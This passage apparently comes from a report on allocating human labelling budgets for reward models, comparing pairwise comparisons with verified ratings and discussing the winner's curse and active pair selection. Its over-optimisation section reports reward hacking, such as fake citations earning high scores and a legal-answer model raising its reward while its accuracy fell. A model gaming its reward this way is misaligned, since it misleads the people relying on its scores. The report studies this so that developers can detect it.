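| Whitfill and Slocum | Comparisons and amounts on the same pairs | No; labellers reported that amounts took about 6–10% longer |
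| Wang and colleagues | Ratings, preferences and both | No; "both" used two sets of labels |
| *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* | Ratings and preferences | No; it matched the responses, not the cost |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | Ways of using the same graded labels | Yes, but this doesn't test which labels to buy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Comparisons with and without ratings | No; the ratings were extra |
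| Ali and colleagues | Finer and coarser versions of the same ratings | Yes, but asking a two-point question might have been cheaper |
| Bao and colleagues | A model trained on expert ratings and existing models | No; only the new model used the expert ratings |

The imbalance is small for Whitfill and Slocum. A developer who skipped the amounts could have collected at most about 10% more comparisons, which would probably have made little difference. The imbalance could be much larger for Wang and colleagues, although their labellers had already read both responses before giving a preference.

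Two groups have tested ratings alone, comparisons alone and a mixture of the two at equal cost, though only in simulations. Fageot and colleagues first gave every answer the same cost and chose the questions at random. All three options recovered the scores of 100 items about equally well, with comparisons alone doing slightly better.

The mixture won once the problem was changed so that errors on the best items counted most, a few items were far better than the rest, and comparisons cost more than ratings. In the most favourable case, accuracy, measured by a weighted correlation, rose from about 0.6 with either kind of label alone to more than 0.9 with a mixture. Any split that gave each kind at least 10% of the budget did about equally well. But that budget could have bought 1,000 ratings of every item. The mixture also used its ratings to decide which items to compare, while the comparisons-only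 version picked pairs at random. Some of the gain may therefore come from better-chosen pairs rather than from having two kinds of label.

Goldberger and Rudi avoid that problem by choosing every question adaptively in all three versions. Their task is to find the best few of 20 to 160 items, with a budget equivalent to four ratings per item. A rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down with a nominal accuracy of 75%, and a comparison has a nominal accuracy of 85%. They measure how far the chosen items fall short of the true best ones.

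Using ratings alone produced a shortfall 1.3 to 16 times that of the mixture. Comparisons alone nearly matched the mixture when a comparison cost twice as much as a rating. When the cost rose to three times as much, the shortfall grew by 57–167% for comparisons alone and by 43–88% for the mixture, which could switch to ratings. Spending half the budget on ratings and then the other half on comparisons did worse than the fully adaptive mixture in 22 of 24 cases, by up to 29%.

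Neither set of simulations includes costly, verified ratings. Both score a fixed list of items, so they also don't test how well a reward model would score new responses.

No trial with human labellers appears to have trained reward models on comparisons only, ratings only and a mixture, with the same amount spent on collecting each. The closest is the Airbnb experiment by Xu and colleagues, which matched working time but had no comparisons-only version.

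## Whether search-then-verify works for a labelling budget

Without a human trial at equal cost, a developer has to judge search-then-verify from evidence about its parts.

### A design for 600 minutes

Suppose the developer has 600 minutes and, as in the first section's example, a comparison takes 1 minute and a verified rating takes 5.

1. A language model writes 16 responses to each of 40 prompts, or 640 in all.
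2. Labellers make 400 comparisons, ten per prompt, and the developer fits a first reward model to them.
3. The reward model scores all 640 responses and so proposes a top response for each prompt.
4. Labellers and checkers spend the other 200 minutes on verified ratings of those 40 responses.
5. The developer refits the reward model to both kinds of label, for example with Zhang and colleagues' joint loss.

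The same money would buy 600 comparisons or 120 verified ratings. As a first test, suppose every label is correct and the developer wants only the best response to each prompt. Each comparison in a knockout eliminates one response, so ten comparisons find the best of 11. The table shows how many standard deviations the chosen response is above the average one, assuming quality follows a bell curve.

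| Cost of a rating | Labels bought | Quality of the chosen response | Scores known per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 600 comparisons | 1.77 | None |
| 5 minutes | 400 comparisons, 40 ratings | 1.59 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 120 ratings | 0.85 | 3 |
| 1.1 minutes | 600 comparisons | 1.77 | None |
| 1.1 minutes | 400 comparisons, 181 ratings | 1.72 | 4 or 5 |
| 1.1 minutes | 545 ratings | 1.69 | 13 or 14 |

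(With 181 ratings, the extra ones go to responses that the comparisons left out.)

Ratings are a poor way to search if each one takes 5 minutes. If each takes 1.1 minutes, all three plans lead to almost equally good choices, and using ratings alone also provides far more scores. Since an unchecked rating takes about as long as a comparison, the case for starting with comparisons depends on how long checking takes.

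The comparisons in this test contain no errors, so rating the winner never improves the choice. The rating only measures how good the winner is, and the developer gives up 0.18 of quality to get it. Verification can correct the choice only if the comparisons contain mistakes.

### Conditions that hold in auctions

Auction methods mostly assume exact answers. In a knockout between 16 responses, the best one has to win four times. If labellers pick the better response 73% of the time, it wins the knockout with probability 0.73⁴, or about 28%. Taking the majority of three labellers in each match raises this to 45% but requires three times as many labels. A fitted reward model is less affected by errors, because it doesn't eliminate a response after one loss and can learn from similar responses. If errors are independent, comparisons can therefore still produce a good shortlist, though they can't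 identify the best response with certainty. Errors that labellers share remain in the shortlist. Xing points out that choosing pairs more cleverly can't make up for labellers' inattention.

Auction theory also assumes that all of a person's answers reflect one valuation, but people sometimes choose one option and rate the other higher. The search can tolerate some of this inconsistency. If the first model's scores have a correlation of ρ with verified ratings, the top-scoring of 16 responses is rated, on average, ρ × 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. This is 1.24 when ρ is 0.7 and 0.53 when ρ is 0.3. More comparisons will raise the correlation if the problem is noise, but not if the two formats measure different things. In that case, the developer has to decide which format defines quality. If it is the rating, the developer can still use comparisons to find candidates, but shouldn't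 let them override a rating when refitting the model.

Nobody can list every possible response the way an auctioneer can list every possible bundle. The best of 100 responses would average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for the best of 16. The developer can still conclude that a response is probably the best of the candidates, but a high rating gives no information about responses that the language model didn't write.

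Checking is easiest when everyone knows the highest possible score, as in the auctions where Nisan and Segal could guess an allocation and confirm it with two value queries. A mathematics problem with a known answer works the same way, because the developer can stop once a response passes. An essay rated 10 out of 10 has only reached the top of the scale, and a better essay may exist.

The developer can instead stop at a response that is good enough, and the best order of questions then depends on how long each kind takes. Suppose the developer will accept any response in the best tenth, and a verified rating shows whether a response qualifies. Rating responses at random until one qualifies takes ten ratings on average, or 50 minutes. If the answers to comparisons are exact, a knockout between 16 responses takes 15 minutes and its winner qualifies 81% of the time. Finding a qualifying response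 by comparing first and then rating the winner therefore takes about 25 minutes on average. If a rating takes 1.1 minutes instead, random rating takes 11 minutes and comparing first takes 20.

Finally, an auctioneer needs to find only one allocation. Keeping the best of 16 responses is nearly the same goal, but training a language model on the reward also requires accurate reward differences between ordinary responses. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, note that a reward model can always pick the best of three responses and still misorder the other two. Verified ratings of the highest-ranked responses are still useful for catching errors among them, but some labels have to go to responses that will never win. Labellers should also rate complete responses, because scores for the parts may not add up to the score for the whole.

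### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose the true values of 16 responses have a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in the first model's scores. If the errors are independent of the true values, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 above the mean. But only half of the variance in scores comes from real differences in quality, so the top-scoring response's true value averages only about 1.25 above the mean, and the rest is scoring error.

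Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the average overstatement as

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum, here 1.77. With an error of 0.5 instead of 1, the winner would score 1.97 and be worth 1.58. With an error of 2, it would score 3.95 and be worth 0.79. More candidates increase both the winner's value and the overstatement, though slowly, since κ is never more than √(2 log N) for N candidates, a bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also uses.

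Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. In an earlier analysis with 16 questions, the best rewrite's real advantage over the others in its group was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage.

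A fresh rating exposes the gap because its error is unrelated to why the response won. In the 16-response example, verified ratings of many winners would average 1.25 instead of 2.5. Similarly, Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 new questions removed the average bias in the reported improvement, for a tenth of the cost of the main search. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, as much as a typical improvement. A single verified rating may also be too noisy to judge one response, even if 40 ratings give a good estimate of how much the model overrates winning responses.

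The rating reveals less of the overstatement if its error is correlated with the first model's error. Suppose half of the variance in the first model's errors comes from a taste for polish that the raters share. The winners' ratings would then average about 1.88, revealing only half of the overstatement.

Collecting more data at random may not expose a model's error about the option it ranks highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on randomly collected data and researchers check its choice using separate data, yet the chosen option is worth nothing. The model has the wrong functional form, and the chosen option lies in a region where this makes its predictions wrong, so someone has to check that option directly.

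### Which responses to rate

A developer who rates only the winners may wrongly correct the scores of the other responses, which also need correcting. The 40 ratings in the original design would come out about 1.25 below the scores. The developer could conclude that every score is 1.25 too high, or that every score is twice as far from the average as it should be. Both explanations fit a typical winner. But an average response has a score of 0 and a true value of 0, so subtracting 1.25 would make its score wrong. It would also leave the gaps between responses twice as large as they should be, and training on the reward depends on those gaps.

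In principle, the developer could tell the two explanations apart by checking whether winners with higher scores are overstated by more. But winners' scores are all fairly similar, so this is hard. If the ratings are exact, the standard error of the correction factor, which should be 0.5, would be as follows:

| Responses with ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 40 winners | 0.15 |
| 40 random responses | 0.08 |
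| 20 winners and 20 random others | 0.07 |

A mixture does best because it covers both ends of the range.

A neural network could also learn the wrong pattern from a sample of winners. If the first model favours long responses, nearly all the winners will be long. Their low ratings can't reliably show whether length is the problem, because there are few or no short responses to compare them with. The error bound for Ranking-Regression avoids this difficulty because Xu and colleagues assume that the developer picks the responses to rate uniformly at random.

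*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) describes the general problem. When an algorithm picks its own training examples, they no longer represent the population, and ordinary training optimises the wrong average. Weighting the examples can correct this. The paper also found that leaving the bias uncorrected can help large neural networks trained on little data, so correcting it isn't always worthwhile.

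*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that weighting requires known selection probabilities. If the developer always rates only the top response, the other 15 have no chance of selection and no weight can represent them. A better plan is to pick 20 of the 40 prompts at random and rate two responses to each, the top one and one of the others chosen at random. Each top response then has a 1 in 2 chance of selection, and each other response has a 1 in 30 chance. Weights of 2 and 30 make the sample represent all 640 responses (20 × 2 + 20 × 30).

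The weights also make the estimate noisier, because it depends mostly on the 20 random ratings. The weights are useful for measuring average accuracy, but a developer who cares mainly about errors at the top can look at the winners separately.

Rating two responses to the same prompt also measures the gap between them. In the example, the first model would predict an average gap of 2.67 between the top response and another chosen at random. The average gap in the ratings would be 1.33, so the developer should halve the model's predicted gaps.

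### A bridge rating

The equivalent of the hybrid auction's bridge bid is to first rate the response that the comparison-only model would choose. The original design does this automatically, since each prompt's only rating goes to the top response.

However, the bridge bid and its labelling counterpart guard against different mistakes. The bridge bid corrects a recorded value that may be far too low. In the labelling design, the leading response's score is probably too high and its verified rating is about right, but the developer may mistakenly compare that rating with the unchecked scores of other responses.

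Suppose the two highest scores are 2.5 and 1.8, which is typical for 16 responses. Responses with those scores are worth 1.25 and 0.9 on average. If the developer rates the leader and gets 1.25, the runner-up looks better because its score is 1.8, although it is probably worse. The table shows the average result under four rules, assuming verified ratings are exact.

| Rule | Average true value |
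|---|---|
| Keep the leader without rating it | 1.25 |
| Rate the leader, and switch if the rating is below the runner-up's score | 1.18 |
| Rate the leader, and switch if the rating is below half the runner-up's score | 1.39 |
| Rate both and keep the higher | 1.50 |

A bridge rating can therefore make the choice worse if the developer uses it carelessly. The third rule works because it also corrects the runner-up's score, using a factor that the developer can estimate from ratings on other prompts. The fourth rule is closest to the auction because the developer switches only to a response with a higher verified rating. With exact ratings, the final choice can't be worse than the comparison-only choice. With rating errors as large as those in the first model's scores, the fourth rule's average falls to 1.33 and the guarantee no longer holds, because a response rated too high by chance can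 replace a better one.

The guarantee also covers only the choice between these responses. A bridge rating can't ensure that the refitted reward model is better than the first one on other prompts. To test that, the developer would have to hold back some ratings and compare both models' predictions with them.

Hu and Tang's experiments suggest a further limit, because fresh checks made reports of progress more accurate but did not reliably improve the choices. They tested a rule that picks the best rewrite on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half. With 16 questions, this ended 1.6 points below accepting whatever scored best, though the difference was not statistically significant. Splitting such a small set may have left too little data for either decision. They also describe lock-in, where a lucky winner keeps its inflated score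 and later candidates have to beat that score. Rating the leader again would remove that advantage, but in the one setting where Hu and Tang drew new questions each round, the final result was no better.

### Which pairs to compare

The developer also has to decide which pairs to show labellers. A search for the best response soon compares strong candidates with each other, and theory offers some support for this. Zhao and Jun argue that the most useful pairs are those whose order is still in doubt. Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3, with a margin of error of 2, and another has an estimated gap of 0.3, with a margin of 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but its sign is already clear, so they would ask about the second pair. Their method needed fewer labels than earlier ones on real preference data. It aims to order every pair correctly, not to estimate the gaps accurately.

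Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, reached a different conclusion. They generated responses to each prompt with 30 language models, used various methods to pick two responses to label, and trained models on the labelled pairs. The table shows how much the reward models improved over an untrained starting model on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, and the average improvement of language models fine-tuned on the same data.

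| Pair chosen for labelling | Reward model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses that are probably strong (two methods) | 0.224 and 0.230 | 0.023 and 0.016 |
| Two random responses | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| The pair whose result is most uncertain | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| One probably strong and one probably weak (two methods) | 0.312 and 0.339 | 0.127 and 0.120 |

Comparing two strong responses produced worse reward models than comparing random ones. Melikidze and colleagues think this is because the choice between two good answers is ambiguous, while pairs with a wide gap in quality give a less noisy signal. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 wide-gap pairs beat fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models benefited less from active selection, needing about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full dataset without it.

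The two results are compatible because Zhao and Jun assume that a simple formula correctly describes people's choices, so only the doubtful pairs need settling, whereas a neural network still has to learn what separates good responses from bad ones. For the 600-minute design, this is a reason to spread most of the 400 comparisons over good and bad responses and use only a few to separate the leaders. A knockout between 16 responses would use more than that on the leaders, since seven of its 15 matches are between earlier winners.

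An AI judge supplied the labels in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, and tests with human labels are less encouraging. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used crowd-sourced human preferences between sequences of simulated actions, and none of the tested methods did better by choosing its own questions than by asking random ones. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) is more positive about small budgets and recommends pairing items adaptively, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, instead of at random.

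Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found that random pairs did well. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, they trained language models on fresh comparisons of the models' own responses, labelled by AI judges. Choosing pairs actively improved win rate little or not at all and made each cycle take about 20 times as long. The extra time is computing time, so active selection might still be worthwhile if human labels were expensive enough. Active selection did prevent some severe failures. In one test with a small model, accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs, mostly because some runs collapsed, but hardly changed with active selection.

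All five studies are about choosing comparisons. None tests whether a developer should use a reward model to choose which responses get verified ratings. The argument is different there because the developer wants to find the model's mistakes.

### When more search makes the result worse

With bell-shaped errors, choosing from more candidates keeps helping, even though the winner's score becomes more inflated. Other kinds of error can make further search harmful. Suppose 1% of responses are worth 0 on average but contain something, such as a fake citation, that earns a huge score regardless of quality. The other 99% behave as in the earlier example.

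| Candidates per prompt | Chance that a faulty response wins | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.70 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.06 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.87 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.15 |

The winner's score rises all the way down the table, but its true value eventually falls. This is reward over-optimisation, and it is the best argument for rating winners. A sample of 40 random responses has a 67% chance of containing no faulty ones, while 40 winners, each chosen from 16 candidates, would include about six.

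Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general formula. If Q(u) is the average true quality of responses at position u in the score ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, then with N candidates

average true value of the winner = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du

As the number of candidates N grows, the weight N u^(N−1) concentrates near the top of the ranking. With 64 candidates, nearly half of it falls on the top 1% of responses. A reward model can therefore rank typical responses well and still select a bad one, if true quality drops among the responses it scores highest. Suppose true quality is bounded and the model's errors are independent of it. If the errors are bell-shaped, the selected response keeps improving as N grows. If extreme errors are somewhat more common, as in the Laplace distribution, the improvement levels off. If they are much more common, the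 selected response eventually becomes no better than a random one.

Such failures were rare in real data. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 responses per prompt, and all the failures they found were in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems, one reward model that was given answers without the questions did best with four candidates, and its accuracy had fallen 6 points by 256. Its accuracy did not clearly decline when it was given the questions too.

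They also propose a check that fits the verification stage. The developer labels the top-ranked responses for some prompts and sees whether they are better than the average response to the same prompt. If not, the developer limits the number of candidates, then tests that limit on other prompts. The 20 pairs of ratings in the revised design would allow a rough version of this check.

Training is a stronger form of search than picking from a list, because the language model can move towards responses that nobody sampled when buying the labels. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model to answer legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon. Oh and colleagues also found that, with a weak judge, win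 rates often exceeded 90% while benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

A developer who spends all 40 verified ratings before training can't detect this. It would be safer to hold some back, train for a while, and then use them to rate the new model's responses. If the reward has risen and the ratings haven't, the developer should stop and refit the reward model. Holding back 20 ratings leaves only 20, or ten pairs, for the first stage, which makes the initial correction less precise.

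### The case for rating first

Starting with ratings makes sense if they take little longer than comparisons. If each rating takes 1.1 minutes, the developer could rate ten responses to every prompt and then make four comparisons among the highest-rated ones. This takes 11 + 4 = 15 minutes per prompt, or 600 minutes for all 40. The ratings would show from the start how far apart the responses are, and the comparisons would separate those with similar scores. At 5 minutes per rating, the same plan would take 2,160 minutes.

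*ActiveUltraFeedback* provides some evidence that ratings can help choose comparisons. One of its methods has the AI judge score all 30 responses to a prompt, then pairs the best with the worst. This improved the reward model by 0.318, about as much as the methods that predicted a wide gap, though those methods needed labels for only two responses per prompt. Even the comparisons in these experiments began as ratings, because the judge scored each response separately on four qualities and the response with the higher average won.

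The closest support from auctions comes from SRVM, the market modelled on British spectrum sales. Soumalias and colleagues found that 20 value queries about random bundles gave a more efficient allocation there than 20 demand queries. But the hybrid auction, which starts with demand queries, was ahead after 42 queries. The researchers suggest that the networks learned more from the early demand queries, even though the requested bundles rarely fitted together.

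Starting with ratings can also be better when they are slow, if many prompts have no usable responses. Comparisons can't reveal this, because they still produce a winner when every candidate is bad. Suppose all 16 responses are useless on half of the 40 prompts, and one rating is enough to recognise such a prompt. Rating one response to each prompt takes 200 minutes. The other 400 minutes allow 20 minutes for each of the 20 remaining prompts, enough for 15 comparisons and a verified rating of the winner. If answers are exact, the developer gets the best of 16 responses on each of these prompts, instead of the best of 11 in the original design. In this example, rating first finds better responses whenever more than about a third of the prompts have no usable ones.
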